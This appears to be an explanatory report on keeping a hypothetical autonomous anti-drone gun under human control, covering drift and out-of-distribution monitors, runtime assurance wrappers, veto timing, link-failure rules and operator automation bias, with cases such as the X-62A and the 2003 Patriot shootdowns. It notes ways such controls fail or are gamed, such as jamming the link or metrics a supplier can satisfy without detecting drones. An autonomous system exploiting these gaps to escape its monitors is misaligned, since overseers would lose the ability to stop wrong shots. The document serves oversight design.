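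### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several models and watch how much they differ. For two classes, let $p_m$ be the drone score from model $m$, $\bar{p}$ the average over $M$ models, and $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ the uncertainty in a score. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) measures disagreement as

$$D = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

If two models both give a drone score of 0.5, each is unsure but they agree, so $D$ is zero. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but $D$ is about 0.49 out of a possible 0.69. This disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such an object.

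*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) provides some evidence that disagreement among models can reveal a problem when confidence doesn't. Disagreement among three models rose on brain scans that researchers had deliberately corrupted, while a single model's confidence did not respond. The rise was small in absolute terms, and artificial corruption is an imperfect substitute for a real change of hospital or scanner.

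Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that models which have settled on similar solutions will agree even when they are all wrong. Five copies of the gun's classifier, trained on the same photographs, hardly any of which show a gull against open sky, would probably all call such a gull a drone. A second model that uses radar, or photographs from another supplier, is more likely to make different mistakes. The classifier and tracker already use most of the computing time available for each frame, so the extra models need their own processor or have to check only some of the frames.

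### Detectors of unfamiliar objects

A gun trained to recognise three classes of object will encounter objects that belong to none of them. Researchers call detecting such objects out-of-distribution detection. New types of drone are a particular problem, and *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) notes that systems which recognise drones by their radio signals are typically designed as if training covered every type.

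The simplest detector flags an object if its highest class score is low. Others use the classifier's internal values, which the gun's recorder can save. The Mahalanobis distance compares these values, $x$, with the average $\mu_c$ for each class $c$, allowing for how much they normally vary:

$$d^2 = \min_c\,(x - \mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the normal variation in the values. Suppose one value usually varies by 1 and another, unrelated to it, by 10. If an object differs from the class average by 4 in both, the first value contributes $4^2 = 16$ and the second only $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

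Li, Lu and colleagues tested both kinds of detector and found them unreliable. They trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, because the network had never had to tell cats from dogs and so had not learned the features that separate them. Across 14 models, detectors based on class scores and set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

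This is worse for the gun because unfamiliar objects are rare. If 20 of its 10,000 tracks are unfamiliar objects, a detector with that performance would flag about 8 of them and 499 ordinary ones. An operator would see about 17 warnings a day, and fewer than 2% would be justified.

Adding a fourth class for "anything else" helps only if its training examples resemble the objects the gun will encounter. In one experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues, a network trained with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other" also rejected bottles and cans, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice. Training on photographs of balloons and kites may therefore help the gun reject balloons and kites but do little for new drone models.

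A supplier's benchmark results are a poor guide to which detector to buy. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared five detectors and found that the best one changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. Buyers should test the candidates on footage from their own base.

Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. Some want it to flag only new kinds of object and expect the classifier to cope with fog or a new camera. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a detector should also flag changed conditions that make predictions unreliable. That seems right for a weapon. The gun should keep working in light mist if trials show that it can, and the fog alarm should sound at the density where the gun failed in trials.

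### Drift

Drift is a gradual change in the gun's inputs or in how well its model performs. To detect it, software compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 warns that this may require instruments that no single mission needs, so the buyer has to ask for them early.

*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) lists the usual tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one quantity, such as image brightness, and finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the training images but 55% of this week's are darker than some level, the gap is at least 0.25. With 300 recent tracks, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.08 about 5% of the time. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of many features at once. A third test trains a new classifier to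 tell old images from recent ones, and if it does better than chance, the images have changed.

None of these tests shows whether the change matters. The first snow alters the background of almost every image and may do no harm, while a new drone that appears in one track out of a thousand will hardly affect the averages. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a monitor, D3M, that looks for changes likely to cause errors. D3M produces many plausible variants of the model's last layer, finds the one that disagrees with the model on the largest share of a batch, and records that share. It first does this on batches of normal data, then sounds an alarm if the share for a new batch is higher than, say, 90% of the normal ones.

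They compared it with other methods on three datasets where the model's accuracy was known to have fallen. The table shows how often each method detected the drop from a batch of 50 inputs, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Method | Heart patients at other hospitals | A new set of everyday photographs | Tissue images from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | 66% | 4% | 89% |
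| Ensemble of models | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Classifier that tells old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

An alarm that sounded at random 10% of the time would have beaten the two 4% results. The disagreement methods were more consistent, but D3M's result for heart patients varied widely between runs. With only 10 inputs, D3M detected the change about 40% of the time on the first two datasets.

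For the gun, a batch should contain 50 separate tracks rather than 50 successive frames, which would all show the same object. At 10,000 tracks a month, a batch takes about three and a half hours to collect. The monitor could catch a dirty lens or the start of the gull migration, but an attack with a new drone would be over before the batch was full.

### Shadow running

The 2020 plan by Porter and colleagues to introduce dangerous functions gradually depends on shadow running, in which a fielded system logs the actions it would have taken but is not authorized to take. They compare this to the training of surgeons, in which junior doctors perform simple tasks under supervision and senior colleagues ask them what they would do in harder cases. Their military example is an uncrewed fighter approved only for reconnaissance, which records when it would have used electronic attack. If the records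 are good enough, evaluators let it use electronic attack, at first with human approval for each engagement.

The riskier function must already exist in its final form, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. The method is also useful for updates. The gun could run its old model, Q30, while a separate processor runs the new one, Q31, on the same images. If their selections differ on 60 of 10,000 tracks, reviewers need to watch only those 60 clips to see which version does better. They won't learn about mistakes that both versions make.

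A month of shadow running gives much better evidence about how Q31 handles birds than about how it handles drones. If Q31 would have made no wrong selection in 9,900 tracks of other objects, its false-positive rate is below about 0.03%, provided the tracks are independent and not repeats of the same few gulls. If it would have selected all 100 drones, its recall could still be as low as 97%. Shadow decisions also don't affect what happens next, so if the gun would have fired at the first of five drones, the log can't show what the other four would have done.

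### Setting the alarm

To choose a threshold, testers need to know how a measure behaves on ordinary days and when something is wrong. They can record it for several weeks, then replay film with known problems, such as blur or fog. For an hourly check of image blur, the results might look like this:

| Alarm if blur exceeds | False alarms a month | Blurred replays caught |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of normal hours | 36 | 19 of 20 |
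| 99% of normal hours | 7 | 16 of 20 |
| 99.9% of normal hours | about 1 | 9 of 20 |

The right row depends on what happens after an alarm. Seven false alarms a month may be acceptable if each means an hour of confirming targets by hand, but not if each switches the gun off. Five unrelated measures, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would together produce about 36 false alarms a month, and people who hear that many may start to ignore them. The "normal" weeks should cover more than one season, because a blur threshold set in July could set off the alarm every evening in December.

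The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 recommends documenting the risk tolerance and acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment. This partly guards against later pressure to loosen them. After a third false alarm in one night, the operator on duty will want to raise the alarm threshold, even though the lens may really be dirty that night.

The commander should therefore be free to make an alarm more sensitive at any time, but should need the test organisation's agreement to make it less sensitive. Operators can report a bad threshold but not change it. The supplier shouldn't be able to change a threshold alone, since fewer alarms make its product look better. The gun's log should record who made each change, when and why. Thresholds should be set again for each new model.

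### When people are judged by a measure

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. This can easily happen to the gun's measures. If headquarters treats a low override rate as a sign of a good unit, operators will hesitate to stop shots. If it holds alarms against the commander, the commander has a reason to ask for higher alarm thresholds.

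Suppliers can game a target without obviously cheating. Suppose a contract rewards low calibration error, and 1% of the objects in the sky are drones, 95% are birds and 4% are crewed aircraft. A classifier that gives every object the scores 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04 has a calibration error of zero but never selects a drone.

The February 2025 guidebook says that using the wrong metric can do more harm than using none. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends revising metrics because technical measures may not match performance in operations, but a supplier with poor results can then always argue that the metric was wrong. Paying suppliers for both recall and a low false-positive rate helps, because moving the selection threshold improves one but worsens the other. The proxy measures should serve only as warnings. The buyer should judge the unit or the supplier using test flights and randomly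 chosen film, labelled by reviewers who have no stake in the result.

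## Give operators controls and automatic limits that act in time

A measure is useful during operation only if someone has a control, such as a setting or a stop button, that improves the measure or limits the harm when it gets worse. For example, if an alarm at dusk shows that the gun's images are blurred, the commander can't improve the light but can change how the gun uses the images, perhaps by making it wait until the operator has confirmed each target. The control also has to work in time, and the gun's operator has only four seconds. All figures for the gun below are invented.

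### Three groups of controls

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes three groups of controls that are now widely accepted in international talks. Puscas credits the grouping to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross.

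Controls on the weapon's parameters limit what it may attack, where, for how long and with what effect. They include fail-safe rules, such as stopping the weapon if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area. Controls on the environment limit what the weapon can encounter, for instance by closing airspace or fencing off land. Human control during use includes supervising the weapon, vetoing a shot and switching it off.

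Controlling the gun's environment is the quickest remedy for one of its worst faults, its inability to tell the base's own drones from the enemy's. The base can ground its drones while the gun is on, or fly them only in a sector where the gun may not fire. Buyers can easily overlook these measures because the environment isn't part of the weapon. The measures work only if people, and sometimes birds, behave as expected. Armies marked and fenced minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues note that this didn't protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

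They expect most situations to require all three groups, and some controls to be stricter where others are weak. For example, if an attack is too fast for a supervisor to follow, the weapon needs tighter limits on its targets and surroundings.

### Which control goes with which warning

The table matches warnings that the gun's software or operator can produce with controls that the base could use.

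| Warning | Control | How soon it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many unfamiliar objects in one part of the sky | Area limit: no firing in that sector | Seconds | Drones can approach through it |
| Blurred images every evening | Time limit: gun off from sunset | Set in advance | No defence at night |
| Models disagree about slow objects | Narrower target class: only drones that fly faster than most gulls | Seconds | Slow drones get through |
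| More tracks than usual peak just below 0.90 | Higher confidence threshold | Seconds | The gun ignores some drones |
| Operators stop many more shots than usual | Closer supervision: the gun waits for confirmation | Seconds | Slower against several drones |
| One selection looks wrong | Abort | Within the veto window | The target may have been a drone |
| Errors increase after an update | Return to the earlier model | Minutes | The earlier model's faults return |

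The confidence threshold is the easiest setting to change, but raising it often helps less than people expect. The gull that the gun selected at dusk had drone scores between 0.91 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.96 would have prevented that selection, but the gun would also have ignored a drone that scored 0.925. When birds and drones get similar scores, the commander needs a different control. Testers should replay film at every permitted threshold beforehand, so that the commander knows how many drones the gun will miss at each one.

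Using a control can also change what a measure means. Once the gun needs confirmation to fire, the operator has no shots to stop, so the override rate drops to zero even if the classifier is getting worse. The software should then count the targets the operator refuses to confirm instead.

### Runtime assurance step by step

Some limits have to work faster than any operator can. Runtime assurance places a runtime monitor, separate software with simple rules, between a complex controller and the machine. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the sequence. The controller proposes an action, and the monitor checks whether the machine would stay safe if it carried out that action. If so, the monitor passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise, it modifies the action or substitutes a safe one. Because the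 monitor is independent of the controller, engineers can test the monitor's rules without understanding a neural network's weights.

One such rule could keep the gun's barrel from pointing at the airfield's control tower, which lies between bearings of 200 and 220 degrees. The fallback is to brake the barrel and hold fire. The monitor can't wait until the barrel reaches 200 degrees, because the barrel takes time to stop. If it turns at $v$ degrees a second, the monitor reacts after $t$ seconds, and the brake slows the barrel by $a$ degrees per second every second, the barrel travels another

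$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

degrees. With $v = 60$, $t = 0.05$ and $a = 120$, that is 18 degrees, so the monitor has to brake at 182. At half the speed, 5.25 degrees is enough. The boundary therefore depends on the speed as well as the bearing. Hobbs and colleagues give a similar example of an aircraft that is still at a permitted distance from its leader but is closing too fast to avoid a collision.

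At the boundary, the monitor can respond in several ways. A filtering monitor changes the command as little as possible, perhaps by slowing the barrel so that it stops at 199 degrees. A switching monitor brakes fully and returns control to the gun's normal software once the barrel is safe. A latched monitor keeps control until, for example, the operator resets it. Latching is probably best for the gun, because if a drone hovered behind the tower, a switching monitor could repeatedly let the barrel swing towards it.

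Like the gun's selection rule, this rule is simple enough to test almost exhaustively. Bearings in steps of 0.1 degrees and whole-number speeds from −60 to 60 degrees a second give 435,600 combinations, which a computer can test quickly.

The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 calls the monitor a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software. The wrapper can work with any algorithm that meets its interface requirements, so the gun could keep the same monitor when the supplier replaces the model. But a monitor makes the system more complex, uses computing power, can slow the software it observes and needs its own verification.

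The guidebook also describes defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge. The rule for the tower needs only the barrel's bearing and speed. A rule about where shells may land would also need the barrel's elevation, the wind and the positions of people and aircraft nearby. If the boundary is too loose, the monitor will allow dangerous shots, and if it is too tight, the monitor will often stop the gun from firing at drones.

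A more basic limitation is that simple rules need inputs the monitor can measure reliably. Instruments can measure the barrel's bearing, an object's speed and the time of day, but none can directly distinguish a gull from a drone. A monitor that had to recognise birds would need its own classifier, which would be as hard to test as the first one. The guidebook suggests machine learning as one way for monitors to detect anomalies, which seems reasonable if the learned detector can only raise an alarm or hold fire, and never permit a shot that the simple rules forbid.

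The monitor can still use indirect evidence. For example, it could block any shot near an aircraft that is broadcasting its position. This rule would protect most airliners regardless of the classifier's score, but not a glider without a transmitter.

### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new flight controllers. Agents trained with machine learning began flying it in December 2022 with a safety pilot on board. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had lacked rules against overloading the airframe, so the team added them before the live flights.

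The aircraft also had older limits that applied whatever the agent did. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the site that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", so the trips have to act early. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the trips confine experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle, which leaves the pilot room to recover.

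The project led to practice dogfights against crewed F-16s in 2023. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and later let the aircraft come within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disengage the agent but never had to during the dogfights, according to The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024).

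This is good evidence that limits let people test an unproven agent at acceptable risk, but weak evidence that the agent is safe. Even if the pilots never took over in 21 flights, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13%. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same agent. The trips work without the pilot, so an agent could have reached a limit even if the pilot never touched the switch.

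Newer monitors intervene more gently. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one that blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn of 180 degrees:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{pilot} + \lambda\,u_{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

The software finds the margin $h$ by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and taking the smallest distance to any limit along the way. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the monitor takes over. If $\beta$ is 1 and the margin is in seconds, the backup supplies under 1% of the command at a margin of five seconds, 37% at one second and 100% at the boundary.

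In September 2024 a human pilot flew the X-62A with this monitor and tried to break its limits. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, although in a test with a 4 g limit, the aircraft exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. Their mathematical guarantee against any overshoot relied on a simplified model of the aircraft, but the real controls responded with a slight delay. The overshoot did no harm, but the gun's monitor would need a margin at the edge of the tower's sector to allow for such delays.

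Those flights did not include a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor around a neural-network controller, tested only in simulation. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School went further by testing protocols to keep autonomous agents within limits set by the operator, according to *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026). *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents in a parallel programme used live infrared data to make 27 intercepts in eight flights.

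Automatic limits have also been used in routine service. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that a system that pulls F-16s up before they hit the ground has saved 13 pilots. The system contains no machine learning and supervises human pilots.

The gun could have the same limits on movement, but it has no equivalent of the aircraft's fallback, which is fairly safe because the aircraft flies steadily with a trained pilot at the controls. Holding fire is safe if the object is a gull, but if it is a drone, the base may lose its fuel store. The buyer therefore has to decide for each limit whether a wrong shot or a missed drone would be worse.

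### How the four seconds run out

A supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a way to do so, according to the ICRC's *Autonomy artificial intelligence and robotics*. The gun's operator has a screen and a stop button in the command post, but very little time to intervene.

| Step | Time taken | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The image travels over the link and appears on the screen | 0.8 s | 3.2 s |
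| The operator reads the screen and decides | 2.5 s | 0.7 s |
| The operator presses the control and the command reaches the gun | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The remaining 0.2 seconds is only an average. If decision times follow a bell curve centered on 2.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, about a third of stop commands will arrive after the gun has fired.

If the gun selects two objects at the same moment, the operator cannot stop the second shot in time. The operator decides about the first object after 3.3 seconds and about the second after 5.8, and the second command reaches the gun after 6.3 seconds, which is 2.3 seconds after it fired. The operator can stop both shots only if the gun makes the two selections at least 2.3 seconds apart.

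The Department of Defense manual on operational testing tells testers to measure how quickly a system responds to its users. For the gun, this measurement would cover part of the last step. The buyer should ask testers to time the whole chain of steps, with several objects on the screen.

### Ways to restore the veto

The table compares what each remedy does when the gun selects two objects at once, assuming drones fly at 30 metres a second.

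| Remedy | Result with two objects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link and display delay to 0.3 s | The second command takes 5.8 s, still too late | New equipment |
| Lengthen the window to 6.3 s | Both commands arrive just in time on average | Drones get 69 metres closer |
| Run one veto window at a time | The operator can check both | The second shot comes after 8 s |
| Add a control that stops all shots | One command can stop both after 3.8 s | Any real drone escapes too |
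| Refuse to fire by default | Neither shot happens without confirmation | A drone may get through if the operator is busy |

Faster equipment helps with single targets but can't solve the problem, because operators spend most of the time reading and deciding. Lengthening the window works for two objects, but five would need 13.8 seconds, and a drone flies more than 400 metres in that time.

Against a single target, a gun that refuses by default and fires as soon as the operator confirms would shoot slightly earlier on average than it does now, because the operator's answer, whether "stop" or "fire", reaches the gun after 3.8 seconds on average. The present default is faster only when the operator is slow, distracted or facing several targets, which is when supervision is weakest.

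The case for firing by default is stronger in a mass attack. Suppose five drones arrive together. By default, the gun would start firing at them after four seconds, if it can aim fast enough. If the operator had to confirm each target, they would not approve the fifth until 13.8 seconds had passed. But under firing by default, the operator can check only the first drone before the gun is due to fire, so the base would rely on the classifier for the other four. The commander should decide before the attack whether to allow this.

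Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" setting out what an autonomous system may do when it acts too fast, or on too many things at once, for people to follow. Devitt models the directive on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would first work through the system's decisions in a slowed-down simulation. Devitt does not say what the specific limits should be.

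For the gun, such a directive might allow firing without confirmation for 30 minutes after the base declares an attack, in one sector only, and with the base's own drones grounded. At all other times, the gun would not fire without confirmation. This seems the best available compromise, but the commander would be approving a type of situation instead of each shot. The directive would not stop the gun from firing at a flock of gulls that crossed the sector during those 30 minutes.

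### When the link fails

Refusing by default also makes a broken link less dangerous. Under the present rule, the gun fires after four seconds unless it receives a veto, so if the link to the command post fails, it fires without supervision.

Under US Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform may engage only targets that an operator has already selected if communications fail. This rule doesn't cover the gun, which is an autonomous weapon on a fixed mount, so the buyer should write a similar rule into the contract.

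The console could send the gun an authenticated message every tenth of a second. If none arrived for 0.3 seconds, the gun would cancel all open veto windows and hold fire. It would need to check for a fresh message immediately before each shot, because the link might fail in the last moments of the window. The console should send each message only after the screen has displayed a new image. Otherwise, the link could appear healthy while the operator was looking at a frozen picture.

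An enemy who learns of this rule can stop the gun from firing by jamming its link. Boulanin and colleagues advise users to plan for jamming and to rely more on other controls, such as limits on targets. For a fixed gun, a buried cable would make jamming much harder, and a second console beside the gun would let a local operator take over. If the base's commanders want the gun to fire without a link, they should treat that as a separate operating mode with its own tests and approval. In that mode, as in an unsupervised night mode, the gun would probably lose its exemption from senior review.

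When the link returns, the gun should stay on hold until the operator has seen a current image and reset the gun. It should then start every count from zero. If no reset were required, an enemy could jam the link in short bursts, and the gun might resume firing before the operator knew what was in the sky.

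## Test whether operators understand the system and can correct it

The veto, the confirmation button and the reset after a lost link are useful only if the operator can recognise a wrong selection. The gun's operator may have a sharp image and plenty of time and still let it fire at a gull, because the screen labels the gull "drone" and the labels have been right all week. Operators can feel sure they understand the gun and be wrong, so testers can't find out whether they will notice such a mistake just by asking them. All figures for the gun below are invented.

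### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, people act on wrong advice, as when the operator lets the gun fire at a gull labelled "drone". In an error of omission, they do nothing because the system raised no alert. The operator might ignore a drone on the screen because the gun hasn't selected it.

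The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can do as much harm. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its accuracy in current conditions justifies. Suppose 98% of the gun's selections are drones at noon, but only 60% at dusk. An operator who stops 10% of selections at both times wrongly stops at least 8% of selections at noon and wrongly allows at least 30% at dusk. On a questionnaire, this operator's trust in the gun could still appear about right on average.

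Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons and found warnings about both too much trust and too little. More than half of the articles are position papers and only three are surveys, so the warnings are based on few measurements.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Trained crews made errors of commission during the invasion of Iraq while using Patriot, the air defence system in which a clock fault had let a Scud through in 1991. On March 23, 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, based on its flight path and speed, and the display showed the missile heading for the battery. The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as friendly, and got no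 reply.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. The crew could have checked the track against a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

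The inquiry attributed the shootdown to the software's criteria and the crew's training rather than to carelessness. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when they should have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the software, but had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The inquiry also thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without warning the airmen.

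On April 2 another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. This time the display showed a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the crew to ready the launchers, not to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew could have checked the mode before readying the launchers.

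In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the Patriot's identification equipment and the poor sharing of information between air defence units. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) similarly describes a series of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings.

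Testers could have looked for both problems beforehand. They could have shown crews a friendly aircraft labeled as a missile and checked whether they caught the false alarm. They could also have asked crews what would happen when they made the launchers ready, which would have tested whether they understood the automatic mode.

### A test for the gun's operators

Testers can pause a recording and ask the gun's operator what the gun will do next. In one clip, an object's score dips after fourteen high frames, so the gun will restart its count. In another, the gun is waiting for confirmation, so it will hold fire. The gun should select a target or fire in half of the clips, so that an operator who always gives the same answer scores 50%.

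Testers also need to insert known errors, because people who can predict a system's output may still miss its mistakes. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who were shown the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output. But showing people a model's workings made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

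The inserted errors should be rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A test in which half of the gun's selections are gulls would therefore make operators look more alert than they will be in service.

Testers could randomly assign 48 trained operators to two groups of 24. One group sees the object's image, its class and the time left. The other also sees an explanation highlighting the parts of the image that raised the drone score. Each operator works four shifts of 50 selections, with the trigger disconnected. Of the 200 selections, 180 are drones and 20 are gulls, balloons or gliders. The operators know that the gun can be wrong, but not how often.

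The group size comes from a standard formula:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the operators' scores. The other two numbers set a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't real and an 80% chance of finding one that is. If $\delta$ is 10 percentage points and $\sigma$ is 12, each group needs 23 people, so a group of 24 has one to spare.

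The pass marks below apply the buyer's earlier requirement for operators to a full shift. The results are one possible outcome.

| Measure | Pass mark | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action predicted correctly | 90% or more | 78% | 91% |
| Wrong selections that the operator tried to stop | 95% or more | 82% | 70% |
| Stop commands that reached the gun in time | 95% or more | 66% (average 3.8 s) | 50% (average 4.0 s) |
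| Drones that the operator wrongly stopped | 5% or less | 9% | 4% |

Neither screen passes. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that explanations raised the operators' overall accuracy from 90% to 93%, because an operator with explanations wrongly stops about 7 drones on average instead of 16. But that operator also fails to recognise an average of 6 wrong selections instead of 3 or 4.

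To find out whether explanations help operators tell drones from other objects, testers can use a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{wrongful override rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. The result is nearly the same without explanations (2.26) as with them (2.28). The explanations only made operators less willing to stop a shot. A further test could show a third group highlights taken from a different image. If that group behaved like the group with real explanations, the content of the explanations would hardly matter.

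To pass, the group has to average more than 95%, because another 24 operators might do worse. If scores near the pass mark have a standard deviation of 6 points, the group has to average about 97% for testers to be 95% confident that the true average is above 95%. Testers should also look at individual scores. An operator who catches 95% of errors in the long run has about a 0.3% chance of catching fewer than 16 out of 20, so anyone who scores that low probably needs more training.

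Operators may become less alert after the test. Airports address this problem by inserting fictional weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check. The base shouldn't do the same on the live console, because a real drone might arrive while the operator is dealing with a fictional gull. It could run a short test on a second console instead.

### Experiments with explanations

The pattern in the table also occurs in real experiments. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

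DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, reported better results. Its 11 research teams tested their systems on about 12,700 people, most of whom took part without supervision, for example through online work platforms. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems with explanations, and that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. But explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Users' preference for explanations is weak evidence to a buyer that they help, because operators may like a screen that makes them perform worse.

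The disagreement may arise from differences in how easily people can use an explanation to check the AI's answer. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. On the gun's screen, highlighting the wings doesn't make it easier to see that the object is a gull, but placing a sharp image from two seconds earlier beside a blurred one probably would.

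None of these experiments tested trained weapon operators. Better evidence about trained professionals comes from medicine. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the rate fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced.

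### Experiments on identifying military aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger experiment in which 9,000 members of the public in nine countries did a military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

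When the recommendation came from an algorithm, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators rely on the gun more. But the experiment compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course. It also had few participants with the most AI background, since only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

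In the newest military study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets had some military training and instruction in AI but were not trained operators of any weapon or targeting system.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The paper gives the rates as 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in its text, and 14% and 23% in its summary tables, but the ratio is similar. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education can help.

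Skill at the task could also explain much of the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, where guessing would score about 50%. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who can identify the aircraft. A fairer comparison would match the groups on their practice scores.

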